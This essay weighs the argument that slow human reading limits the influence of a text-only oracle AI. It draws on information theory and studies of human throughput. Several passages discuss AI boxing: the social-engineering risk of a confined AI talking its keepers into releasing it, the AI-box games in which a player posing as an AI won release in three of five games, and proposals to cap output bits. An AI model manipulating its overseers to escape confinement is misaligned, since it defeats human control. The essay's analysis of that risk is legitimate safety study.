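# Human reading and decision speed as a limit on AI influence

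## The argument that slow readers limit what an AI can do

Some AI systems act directly on the world by running programs, moving money or controlling machines. Others only write text, so they can affect the world only through people who read it and act on it. People take in information slowly. According to the bandwidth argument, this means that even a very capable AI that only writes text can have only a small influence on the world.

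The argument is most plausible for a question-answering AI, which AI safety writers call an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and can interact with people only through text messages. Suppose a health ministry keeps one in a locked room and allows a single official to question it. The ministry has money for only one of two vaccines, and she asks which to buy. The AI composes its answer in a fraction of a second. She spends four minutes reading it, thinks it over during lunch and signs an order. The AI has no network connection and no other reader, so it can affect the world only through what she reads in those four minutes.

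The argument can then run like this:

1. The AI can affect the world only through text that a person reads.
2. A person takes in only a few bits of information per second.
3. The AI's influence cannot exceed what the person takes in.
4. So the AI's influence on the world is small.

These four lines are a reconstruction. The writers who come closest to the argument each assert part of it, but none of them concludes from slow reading that an AI's influence is small.

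The claim that the AI acts only through text is true by construction in the ministry's locked room, but it fails as soon as somebody lets the AI send e-mail or run code. The claim about slow people is empirical. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts human throughput, the rate at which a person turns information into task-relevant choices, at about ten bits per second. The third line sounds like a truism, and information theory proves something close to it on one reading of "influence". The difficulty is the word "small" in the conclusion, because the unit of measurement is unclear.

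The Oxford paper rejects the idea that an AI must be safe if it can communicate only through text. The main danger it describes is social engineering, in which the AI persuades its keepers to give it power. As evidence, it cites a series of games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and other people played the gatekeeper. Each gatekeeper who kept him in would receive ten dollars. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of the five games. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence of how a real guard would respond to a real AI. Still, both sides communicated at ordinary human speed, and this did not prevent three gatekeepers from being persuaded.

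### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

The argument's vocabulary comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Four of the theory's terms recur throughout the debate, each with a narrower meaning than in everyday use.

A *bit* is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. Two coins can land in four ways, so reporting the result takes two bits. Three coins can land in eight ways and take three bits. In general, n bits single out one of 2^n equally likely options. Zheng and Meister point out that the game Twenty Questions depends on this growth, since the answers to twenty well-chosen yes/no questions can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, things.

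*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a set of possibilities, in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a fair die is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Uneven odds lower the entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an onlooker can usually guess the result. Likewise, if the ministry official is already 90% sure that the AI will name vaccine A, the AI's verdict alone carries 0.47 bits on average.

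*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. Zheng and Meister write it as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A at the start and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows C. Take the die again. A friend peeks and reports that the number is even. Three faces remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the report removed exactly one bit. Now take an answer that may be wrong. Either vaccine is equally likely to be the better one, and the AI names the right one nine times in ten. Before she reads the answer the official faces one bit of uncertainty; afterwards the odds stand at nine to one, which leaves 0.47 bits. The answer was worth 0.53 bits to her. An AI that answered at random would give her nothing. An AI that always named the worse vaccine would give a full bit to anyone who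 knew its habit, since mutual information measures how closely two things go together and takes no account of whether a statement is true.

*Channel capacity* is the highest rate at which a link, such as a cable, a nerve cell or a person, can pass on information reliably. The rate depends on the input, and capacity is the rate for the most favourable input. For the answerer who is right nine times in ten, the most favourable questions are those whose true answers are "yes" and "no" equally often, which yield the 0.53 bits per answer just calculated. At one answer every two seconds, that gives a capacity of about 0.27 bits per second. If the true answer is "yes" nine times in ten, the yield drops to 0.21 bits per answer, even though the answerer is just as accurate. "Reliably" means that a sender can make errors as rare as she likes by spreading a long message over many answers with suitable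 redundancy. This is possible at any rate below capacity but at no rate above it.

Zheng and Meister draw the same distinction with a typist. A typist copying a manuscript that repeats one letter for pages conveys almost no information, because the source has almost no entropy. Her typing reveals her capacity only when the copy is legible and in a language she has practised. They add that people seldom work at capacity outside demanding jobs and competitions. This helps the bandwidth argument, because an official doing routine reading is probably working below capacity, whatever that capacity is.

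### What "limit" can mean

The claim that slow reading limits an AI may be about how fast a reader takes in information from a text, measured in bits per second. By itself, a limit on this rate only slows the AI down, because the total still grows with time. At ten bits per second, a reader takes in 2,400 bits in four minutes and 288,000 in an eight-hour day. An AI that can wait is not much worse off than one with a faster reader, unless the matter is urgent or the reader loses patience.

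There may also be a limit on how many outcomes the AI can choose among. This limit depends on the total number of bits the AI can send, regardless of speed. If the official accepts only the letter A or the letter B, the AI can steer her towards at most two courses of action, however intelligent it is. Ten bits would allow up to 1,024. This is a real constraint when somebody restricts the total to a handful of bits, but human slowness comes nowhere near doing that. The 2,400 bits of a four-minute read can distinguish 2^2,400 possibilities, a number with 723 digits.

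The size of the consequences depends on the stakes, meaning the difference in value between the outcomes that a decision chooses among. People measure stakes in lives, money or years, which a count of bits does not include. One letter, A or B, can settle which paper the ministry buys for its printers or which vaccine ten million people receive. If the official was equally unsure beforehand, the letter carries the same information in both cases. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, Weaver warns that information in Shannon's sense is not meaning, since a message heavy with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. If bits do not measure what a message means, they are unlikely to measure the consequences of acting on it.

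The conclusion of the bandwidth argument, that "the AI's influence on the world is small", is a claim about consequences, but its premises concern only the rate of uptake and, with a cap on reading time, the number of outcomes. A defender would have to add a premise, perhaps that each bit a person takes in can change the value of the outcome only by some modest amount. That is true when the official buys paper but false when she buys vaccines. The missing premise cannot be derived from information theory for the general case, because the formulas above contain probabilities but not the values of outcomes.

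Slow reading does limit how detailed a set of instructions an AI can pass through one person in a day. Someone who must carry out a plan by hand, exactly as the AI specifies it, has to take in the whole specification. At ten bits per second, a million-bit design would take her nearly 28 hours without sleep. But this limit on detail is much weaker than the argument's original conclusion, because a very short plan can do more harm than an intricate one.

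### Where versions of the argument occur

In *A BOXED AI*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk, aphyer presents a thought experiment about limiting how many bits a confined AI can send. A superhuman AI would beat anybody at chess but would find it very hard to win at tic-tac-toe against a competent opponent, because the game offers so few moves. By analogy, aphyer suggests, an AI may be able to manipulate its keepers only if its interactions with them are complex enough. aphyer therefore imagines guards who let through only a fixed number of bits, n. The AI may survey every possible future, but it can choose among only 2^n of them, and if n is small enough, even a hostile AI may be unable to talk its way out.

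This argument concerns the number of outcomes, and aphyer applies it to one consequence, the release of the AI. Commenters on the post questioned both the argument and this application. One said that "how many bits" is not a well-defined question, because a long run of rain forecasts carries many bits and persuades nobody, while a conversation might persuade someone. Another said that, for an operator with enough patience, "one bit at a time is unlimited bits".

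*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes a similar proposal in passing. The oracle's guards would limit its output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which allows about 1.6 bits per answer. According to the paper, successful manipulation would then probably take considerably longer. Letting the oracle state a probability to three significant figures would allow roughly a thousand values, or about ten bits, per answer. This would increase the risk, though the guards may then need fewer follow-up questions. The paper also acknowledges that, even with limited output, the oracle could still steer human development through the content of its answers.

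In both proposals, the guards impose the cap because they do not trust the ordinary pace of human reading to protect them. A person who accepted the bandwidth argument would see little need for a cap.

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink implants electrodes in people's brains, has often complained that humans communicate too slowly. Business Insider's *Elon Musk has some really strange ideas about connecting computers* reports that he told Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that humans are "bandwidth-limited". On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018 (Fortune, 2018), he said that "we have a bandwidth problem" (quoted in Zheng and Meister). He said fingers are too slow for communicating, and that Neuralink exists to build a faster interface so that people can live in symbiosis with AI.

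Elon Musk returned to the theme in August 2024. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*, reported that Neuralink's long-term aim was to improve the symbiosis between humans and AI by increasing how much a person can communicate. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk estimates that people average less than one bit per second over a day, reasoning that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. He says that for an AI communicating at terabits per second, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree".

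Musk's arithmetic is loose. It counts a token as one bit, but English carries roughly one bit per character by the estimate that Zheng and Meister use, and a fast typist at ten bits per second would pass 86,400 bits in under two and a half hours. An average that includes sleep is also a poor measure of capacity. More importantly, Musk is mostly describing how slowly people send information, while the bandwidth argument concerns how slowly they receive it. He worries that the AI would get bored waiting for people to spit out a few words, and he does not conclude that an AI that writes text would be weak. He also observes in the same conversation that a single symbol can convey far more than a few words otherwise could if it refers to an idea the listener already has, which counts against the bandwidth argument.

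Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, answer the 2018 remark under the heading "The Musk illusion". They write that a person could do any one of about 2^10 things in the next second, so it feels as though she could do them all at once, but she does them one at a time. On this account, thinking limits her speed far more than her fingers do. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about ten bits per second, and say he could just as well use a telephone, whose data rate suits human speech.

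The prediction conflicts with Musk's forecast, in the 2024 interview, of perhaps a megabit per second within five years. Zheng and Meister describe one implant that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes speech at up to 62 words a minute, half the pace of their typist. Both are slower than ten bits per second, so they do not show whether a better device could exceed that rate.

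If Zheng and Meister are right, the premise that people are slow is harder to reject, because no device between the official and the screen would speed her up much. They expect machines to take over environments such as roads, which people built for creatures that process ten bits per second, and to run them at kilobits per second. They advise humans to stay out, as a snail should avoid the highway. They therefore do not infer from human slowness that machines will have little effect on people. But their example concerns machines that act directly, so it does not refute an argument about text.

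## How the figure of ten bits per second was measured

Zheng and Meister calculated their figure from existing data, without running a new experiment. According to The New York Times (2024), Meister was teaching an introductory neuroscience class and wanted to give his students some basic numbers about the brain. He found that nobody had established how fast information flows through the nervous system. He and Zheng, his graduate student, gathered timed performances, such as typing speeds, world records and old laboratory studies, and converted each one into bits per second.

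### Counting only the differences that matter

The conversion starts with how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do in the next second. The observer would have almost no uncertainty about an unconscious person and a good deal about someone playing tennis. In principle, the observer could measure this uncertainty by recording many one-second snippets of behaviour and calculating the entropy from how often each kind occurs.

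But the result depends on how finely the observer measures. If a person scratches her toe, an observer who records the movement in microns will distinguish far more actions than one who records it in centimetres, and will calculate a higher entropy for the same scratch.

Zheng and Meister solve this by fixing a task. For a typist who is copying a manuscript, pressing E and pressing R are different actions because they produce different copies. Striking a key in 91 milliseconds or in 92 makes no difference to the copy, so they treat that variation as noise. They also ignore her yawns and blinks. What remains is the mutual information between her actions and the context in which she acts:

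I = H(A) − H(A|C)

A stands for the actions a person might take in the next second, and C is the context, including the task and everything she has done so far. For a performance longer than a second, the rate is the total number of bits divided by the time.

If the typist makes no mistakes, an onlooker who can see the manuscript can predict every key. H(A|C) is then zero, so I equals H(A). Many of the examples assume no mistakes. Mistakes lower the figure, as they lowered the value of an AI's answer that was right only nine times in ten.

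### From typing speeds to decks of cards

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. Twenty-six letters and a space bar would seem to allow log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per keystroke, which would put her at almost 48 bits per second. But English is so predictable that Zheng and Meister count only about one bit per character:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

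They add that expert typists depend on this predictability, and slow down drastically when they have to copy random characters.

Few people type that fast. The New York Times reports that that speed comes from a Finnish study of 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute. The same calculation gives the average volunteer about 4.25 bits per second.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both researchers, Meister says that perception alone also runs at about ten bits per second. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that the typist's fingers might hold her back. His evidence includes a sport in which competitors examine a Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory, which separates looking from turning.

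In 2023 an American, Tommy Cherry, solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent looking at it first. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2^65. (Zheng and Meister print 10¹⁶, but their 65 bits fit the larger number.) To solve the cube he had to know which arrangement he faced, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister observe that such competitors divide their time about equally between looking and turning. This suggests that their hands are not much slower than their eyes.

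The rate depends on which period is used. Over the whole performance, which took 12.78 seconds, the 65 bits come to only 5.1 bits per second. Both figures are legitimate, but the higher one covers only the time spent taking in the cube.

Cherry also had to remember the arrangement for several seconds, so his memory may have been the bottleneck. To check this, Zheng and Meister looked at contests that require longer storage. In "5 Minute Binary", contestants study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then have fifteen minutes to write them down. The record is 1,467 correct digits, each worth one bit, so the champion memorised 4.9 bits per second. In "Speed Cards", contestants inspect a shuffled deck for as long as they like, but may not begin to reconstruct it until five minutes after they first saw it. The 52 cards can be arranged in about 2^226 orders, and the 2018 record holder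 needed 12.74 seconds of inspection, a rate of 17.7 bits per second.

The card player had to store the information for far longer than the cube solver, yet took it in faster. Zheng and Meister conclude that the need for storage does not explain the low rate. That seems right but incomplete. The rates in the two memory contests differ by a factor of 3.6, even though both involve champions memorising arbitrary symbols, so the form of the material evidently matters a good deal.

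The table below lists their other estimates, apart from listening, speech and reading, which they put between 13 and 45 bits per second.

| Activity | Time over which the rate applies | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | minutes | about 5 |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | minutes | about 7 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 |
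| StarCraft, professional players | minutes | 10 |
| Rapid arm movements between targets | about 15 seconds | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Recognising drawn objects | half a second | 30–50 |

Some of these entries are rough. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister count 36 ways to place the most versatile piece and assume three to four pieces a second. A choice among 36 equally likely placements carries 5.2 bits, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second. They publish a rate of 7, which one gets only by multiplying 36 by the number of pieces before taking the logarithm. For StarCraft, a strategy game, they credit champions with 1,000 actions a minute and one bit per action. That comes to 16.7 bits per second, the figure in their text, but their table lists 10.

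The figure for object recognition, the fastest activity in the list, comes from a study that George Sziklai published in 1956. He showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most people recognised two and one person recognised three. Sziklai assumed that each object came from a stock of about a thousand nouns that an artist could draw, so each object carries ten bits, and two objects in half a second give 40 bits per second. (Zheng and Meister assign 20 bits to each object, apparently by mistake, but reach the same total.) The calculation counts only the time the drawings were visible, not the time people took to name them. It describes a short burst and is no reason to think that anyone could sustain that rate for a minute.

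Zheng and Meister describe many of their numbers as rough estimates, probably reliable to within a factor of two. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* accordingly gives the range as about five to twenty bits per second, though object recognition lies outside it. These discrepancies matter little to their main argument, which concerns the gap between the information rates of behaviour and the senses. They calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times what a person uses, so correcting the estimate by a factor of five would not close the gap.

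The bandwidth argument does not depend on a precise figure either. At 50 bits per second instead of ten, the ministry official would take in the same information in 48 seconds instead of four minutes, but she would still have one order to sign.

### Lamps and arrows in the laboratory

Psychologists have run controlled experiments since the 1950s. These add to the evidence from champions and professional typists, who are unusual people and whose performances weren't set up to measure information. In 1952 William Hick placed people in front of between two and ten lamps, which lit up in random order, and asked them to press the matching key. Their response time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight.

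Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Inference*, give the usual formula:

RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

RT is the response time, n is the number of alternatives, a is a fixed delay and b is the extra time for each bit. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 with difficulty measured in bits and found that response time rose with it in a straight line. Zheng and Meister put the resulting rate at five bits per second and report that other designs gave rates from a few bits to ten bits per second.

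In the formula, five bits per second means that b is 0.2 seconds, so moving from three lamps to seven, which adds one bit, adds 0.2 seconds. This rate leaves out the fixed delay a. If a were also 0.2 seconds, a choice among seven lamps would take 0.8 seconds, and dividing its three bits by the full time would give 3.75 bits per second. Hick's design has an advantage over the sporting records because the experimenter knows exactly how many options there are and how likely each one is, and doesn't have to estimate the entropy of English or decide which keystrokes in a video game are redundant.

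A later experiment seems to find an even lower limit. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) studied cognitive control, the process by which people select and prioritise information to act on it. They showed volunteers one, three or five arrows, each pointing left or right, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, then covered the arrows with diamond shapes. The volunteers pressed one of two buttons to show which way most of the arrows pointed, and guessed if they could not tell. The analysis covered thirty people, who each completed 864 trials over two sessions.

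When all the arrows agreed, people were right at least 95% of the time on average, however briefly they saw them. With three arrows against two, they were right 75% of the time after two seconds and only 56% after a quarter of a second, close to the 50% expected from guessing. To estimate capacity from these scores, Wu and colleagues assumed that people repeatedly pick a random group of arrows, large enough to form a majority, until they find a group that all point the same way. With a three-to-two split, only one of the ten possible groups of three is unanimous, so a person has to scan thirty arrows on average. The model that best fitted the scores gave a capacity of 3.45 bits per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.12 to 3.70.

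Wu and colleagues' figure of 3.45 "bits per second" is not a throughput, as Zheng and Meister's ten is, so comparing the two does not show that conscious control runs three times more slowly than typing. Wu and colleagues define capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of arrows a person scans in a second, so 3.45 means about eleven arrows per second. An ordinary rate of 3.45 bits per second would amount to 207 bits per minute, but by their definition the capacity per minute is the logarithm of 656 arrows, which is only 9.4.

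Their measure gives a much lower figure for the same experiment. In the condition where people did best, with a single arrow on the screen for half a second, they were right 97.6% of the time and took 0.54 seconds to respond. That comes to about 1.6 bits per second. A choice between left and right carries at most one bit, so this figure reflects the design of the experiment at least as much as the people in it.

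The strategy Wu and colleagues assumed is also open to question. Their model predicts that people will do worse when the arrows are split four to one than when they are split two to one, but people did better, perhaps because a single arrow pointing the other way stands out. They tested only a visual task, and they predict, but have not shown, that other kinds of thinking have a similar capacity. The experiment supports the idea of a narrow bottleneck, but it cannot confirm the figure of ten bits per second.

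### Movement and posture

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate omits most of what a nervous system does. He told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would produce "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a critique, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

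In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second. He takes 14 groups of joints, allows each ten positions and samples them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10. Angle writes for Paradromics, a company that builds brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, but he uses this number to show how much more the body can do than the mind seems to use, not to dispute the estimate of ten bits per second.

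As a measure of throughput, 465 is too high. It is calculated as if every joint could take any position regardless of the others, although Angle himself mentions that the mechanics of the body rule out many combinations. It also treats posture in each tenth of a second as independent of the last, whereas a knee that is half bent now will still be roughly half bent a moment later. And it includes differences in posture that don't matter to what the person is trying to do. This last problem, the one with the scratched toe, is Zheng and Meister's reason for specifying a task.

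That reply does not fully answer Sauerbrei's point, because small ankle corrections matter a great deal when somebody crosses a stream on wet stones. The method could cover such a case, and Zheng and Meister have applied it to an insect reflex. They calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second from another team's recordings of the turning force that a tethered fly exerts when its surroundings rotate. They concede that the recordings capture only one dimension of flight control and that a freely moving fly may reach a higher rate. Taking a similar measurement of people walking over rough ground would test Sauerbrei's claim more fairly than counting joint positions.

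The dispute matters less for an AI that only writes text, because the signals that keep the ministry official upright in her chair do not carry the AI's answer to her. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that he considers the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, a preprint on brain-computer interfaces, proposes reconciling the low figure with the complexity of what people do by separating the choices that change a task's outcome from the work of carrying them out. A skilled cube solver makes only a few high-level decisions each second, such as which face to turn next or whether to change strategy. The measure counts these decisions but not the grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch that each turn also requires. Trained movement programs, the spinal cord and the mechanics of the cube handle those.

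The same account applies to language, where a few words can bring to mind a large body of knowledge that the speaker and listener already share. Musk made a similar observation about symbols.

Jiang presents no new measurements. All existing estimates come from people acting through natural bodies and ordinary tools, so they do not rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the head that never reaches the fingers or the voice. The paper leaves open whether such a stream exists and how fast it might be, which are empirical questions.

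### Unconscious processing

Another objection is that people may take in much more than they can report. Millions of images pass over the retina every day, and the brain may store a large share of them without the person knowing.

Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, which changed part of the wiring in their visual cortex. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees, whereas the ordinary world contains edges at all angles across 180 degrees. Even perfect adaptation to the stripes would amount to log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The number is small because the statistics of natural scenes are much the same in every part of the visual field, so the brain does not have to learn them separately for each point.

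Zheng and Meister are similarly suspicious of reports of photographic memory. In a 1970 study, one person apparently memorised a pattern of 10,000 random dots after looking at it for two minutes, which would require close to 100 bits per second. They note that no supporting reports have appeared since. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have acquired 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about four bits per second.

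The city calculation is a persuasive reply, because it shows how a feat that looks superhuman can fit within the limit. The kitten calculation is weaker, because it covers only one kind of learning, in which the brain adjusts to a general feature of its surroundings. We can learn little from it about how many faces, phrases or habits a person may pick up without noticing. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious stimuli could in theory bypass the limit, and say only that nobody has convincingly proposed how.

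The formula already deals with part of the objection, since it compares a person's actions with their context, whether or not she is aware of the connection. Suppose a turn of phrase inclines the official towards one of the vaccines without her noticing. If this affects her order, it also affects the mutual information between the text and the order. The count leaves out only influences that do not show in the task at hand, such as a change of attitude that first affects another decision a year later.

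### A rate for one person doing one task

Throughput can be measured once a task is fixed, but fixing the task also limits what the result means. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that they cannot easily define a throughput for dancing or dreaming, which have no correct solution that would separate signal from noise. Even with a fixed task, the choice of units can change the result. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, cites about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

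Ten bits per second is therefore the rate of a skilled typist copying English, and roughly the rate of people doing other demanding tasks, rather than a fixed property of a person. The ministry official might approach that rate if she had to copy out the AI's answer. Her actual task is to choose between two vaccines, which takes at most one bit. Spread over four minutes of reading, that is about 0.004 bits per second. Both figures are correct because they measure different tasks.

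In The Transmitter, Meister explains the measure as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. Neither the measure nor the formulas it is built on account for how much a decision matters. Angle remarks that Hamlet spends his whole soliloquy on a choice between two options. The measure counts that choice, whether to go on living, as one bit.

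## How much a reader takes from a text

The figure of ten bits per second for a typist assumes that each character of English carries about one bit, an estimate that originally came from a guessing game. Measuring how much an official takes from an AI's written answer requires the same estimate, to convert words into bits.

### Guessing the next letter

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a player to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a twenty-seventh letter. She kept guessing until she found each letter, then moved on to the next with all the earlier text in front of her. In one passage of 102 characters, she got 79 on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight. In a simpler version with one guess per letter, most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue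 in several ways.

A list of how many guesses the player needed for each letter contains the same information as the text. Suppose she had a twin who always guessed exactly as she did. Given only the list (1, 1, 1, 5 and so on), the twin could rebuild the passage by making that many guesses for each letter. The list is easier to analyse than the text because most of its entries are ones.

Let qᵢ be the share of letters that the player finds at guess number i. Shannon proved that the entropy per letter, F, lies between two sums:

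Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

A small case shows why the scores give a range. Say the player finds 80% of the letters at the first guess and the other 20% at the second. Perhaps every letter was a choice between two candidates with odds of 80 to 20, which makes 0.72 bits per letter. Or perhaps 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were even choices between two candidates, of which she won half. That makes only 0.4 bits per letter. Her score would be the same either way, so all it reveals is that the entropy lies between 0.4 and 0.72. (Strictly, the lower bound holds only for a perfect guesser, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it was safe for a human one.)

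Based on letter frequencies alone, the estimated entropy of English is 4.03 bits per character. When a player could see about 100 preceding letters, she guessed the next one correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 samples, and the bounds on the entropy fell to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The usual figure of one bit is a round number near the middle of that range.

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon took his samples from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and that his wife was the only person who played his guessing game. They repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions about sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. All the trials together gave an estimate of about 1.4 bits per character, but their final estimate was 1.22. *Information Theory and Language*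 explains that the lower figure comes from trials in which people guessed well. Ren and colleagues also found that small samples can make the entropy estimate too low, so Shannon's hundred samples for each length of context were probably too few.

Other researchers had players bet on the next character instead of guessing it. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked twelve people to assign odds to all 27 characters, and the resulting estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Betting gives more information per prediction than guessing, but it takes much more effort. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most people gave up before the end.

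A language model can do the same job by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The average surprisal of the tokens that actually follow gives an upper bound on the entropy. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 925 Reddit stories and obtained 2.56 nats per token. A nat is 1.44 bits, so this is 3.7 bits per token, or between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token.

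The figure also depends on how much text comes before. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four smaller models on web text. With 100 characters of context, the estimates lay within Shannon's bounds, but they kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poetry was harder to predict, and its estimates did seem to level off. One bit per character is therefore a fair estimate for a short answer in ordinary prose, but probably somewhat high for the last chapter of a long report.

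### Why the rates for reading and speech disagree

Zheng and Meister calculate their reading rate from eye movements. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters before jumping to the next. That is 28 to 45 letters per second, or 28 to 45 bits per second at one bit per letter.

These rates correspond to between 336 and 540 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of reading studies puts silent reading at roughly 240 words a minute. That is four words or twenty characters a second, so about 20 bits a second. The calculation from eye movements gives a higher rate because it counts every pause of the eyes as progress through new text, but readers often look back or look twice at the same word. Zheng and Meister also support the slower figure when they write that a speed reader can triple the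 usual rate to reach 700 words a minute, which implies a usual rate of about 233.

Estimates for speech differ even more. Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated 39 bits per second across 17 languages by multiplying the speech rate by the information in each unit of speech. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, found 13.2 bits per second in recorded English conversations. The first estimate concerns sounds and the second words, but the estimates differ mainly because Bergey and DeDeo used a language model that could take into account more than half a minute of preceding speech. For example, the rare word "protein" carries many bits by itself, but very few at the end of a sentence advising people to eat more fish because it provides healthy protein. Across 54,958 stretches of twelve words, the average was 4.04 bits per word, and more than a tenth of the words carried less than half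 a bit.

Even 13 bits per second may be too high. The model had little training on conversation and no data on the speakers' gestures, so an attentive listener may predict the next word better than it did, though a distracted listener may do worse.

| Activity | What the estimate counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from eye movements | 28–45 letters per second, one bit each | 28–45 |
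| Speech in 17 languages | speech, with little allowance for context | 39 |
| Reading, from measured speed | 240 words a minute, one bit per character | 20 |
| Conversation in English | words, given the preceding half-minute | 13 |
| Listening to a presentation | 160 words a minute, one bit per character | 13 |
| Typing from a manuscript | 120 words a minute, one bit per character | 10 |

All these rates are higher than the typist's, partly because people read and talk faster than they type, and partly because nobody checks what a reader takes in. A typist's mistakes lower her measured throughput, but the estimate for a reader counts every letter in the text as taken in. By this method, a speed reader at 700 words a minute would take in about 60 bits per second. Zheng and Meister put the true rate well below that because speed readers understand less of what they read. The figure of 20 bits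 per second is best understood as the rate at which ordinary prose reaches a reader, who may take in much less.

### What 1,500 bits tell the reader

Suppose the ministry official asks the AI to explain its choice of vaccine, and it writes 300 words. At five characters a word and one bit per character, the answer holds about 1,500 bits, and she needs 75 seconds to read it. Shannon's bounds give a range of 900 to 1,950 bits. An AI's prose may lie towards the lower end, since Scharringhausen (2026) found in *Entropy in Large Language Models* that language models' output has lower entropy per word than written or spoken English.

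But the official learns fewer than 1,500 bits about vaccines, because many of those bits only determine how the AI phrases its points. "The trial was small" and "few people took part in the trial" mean the same thing, and she will soon forget which one she read.

In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, Sivan and Tsodyks (2024) tried to separate meaning from wording in twenty spoken stories, many about moments of danger. They used a language model to calculate the surprisal of each clause given the story so far, then calculated it again after giving the model a paraphrase of the whole story. Because the paraphrase already supplied the meaning, the remaining surprisal came from the wording, and the difference between the two results estimates the information in the meaning. In one story, a boy scout running a race gets a cramp and starts yelling for help. This clause carried 25.2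 bits without the paraphrase and 14.0 with it, which leaves an estimated 11.2 bits for the meaning.

Clauses in these stories averaged about 45 characters and carried about 40 bits, half of them for meaning. At that rate, a 300-word answer would contain around 33 clauses and 670 bits of meaning. This conversion is rough because an AI's explanation of a vaccine is very different from a story about a narrow escape. Another problem is that the method assumes each clause has only one meaning in its context. It also sometimes gives a negative amount of information, which Sivan and Tsodyks acknowledge is an error.

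The official may learn far less than even 670 bits. The calculation measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict from only the preceding words, not how much of it is new to her. If she wrote the ministry's policy on vaccines herself, she will learn nothing from a paragraph explaining it. She may also skim. If she reads the first sentence, glances at the middle and stops at the recommendation, she has seen perhaps 60 of the 300 words, and so at most 300 of the text's 1,500 bits.

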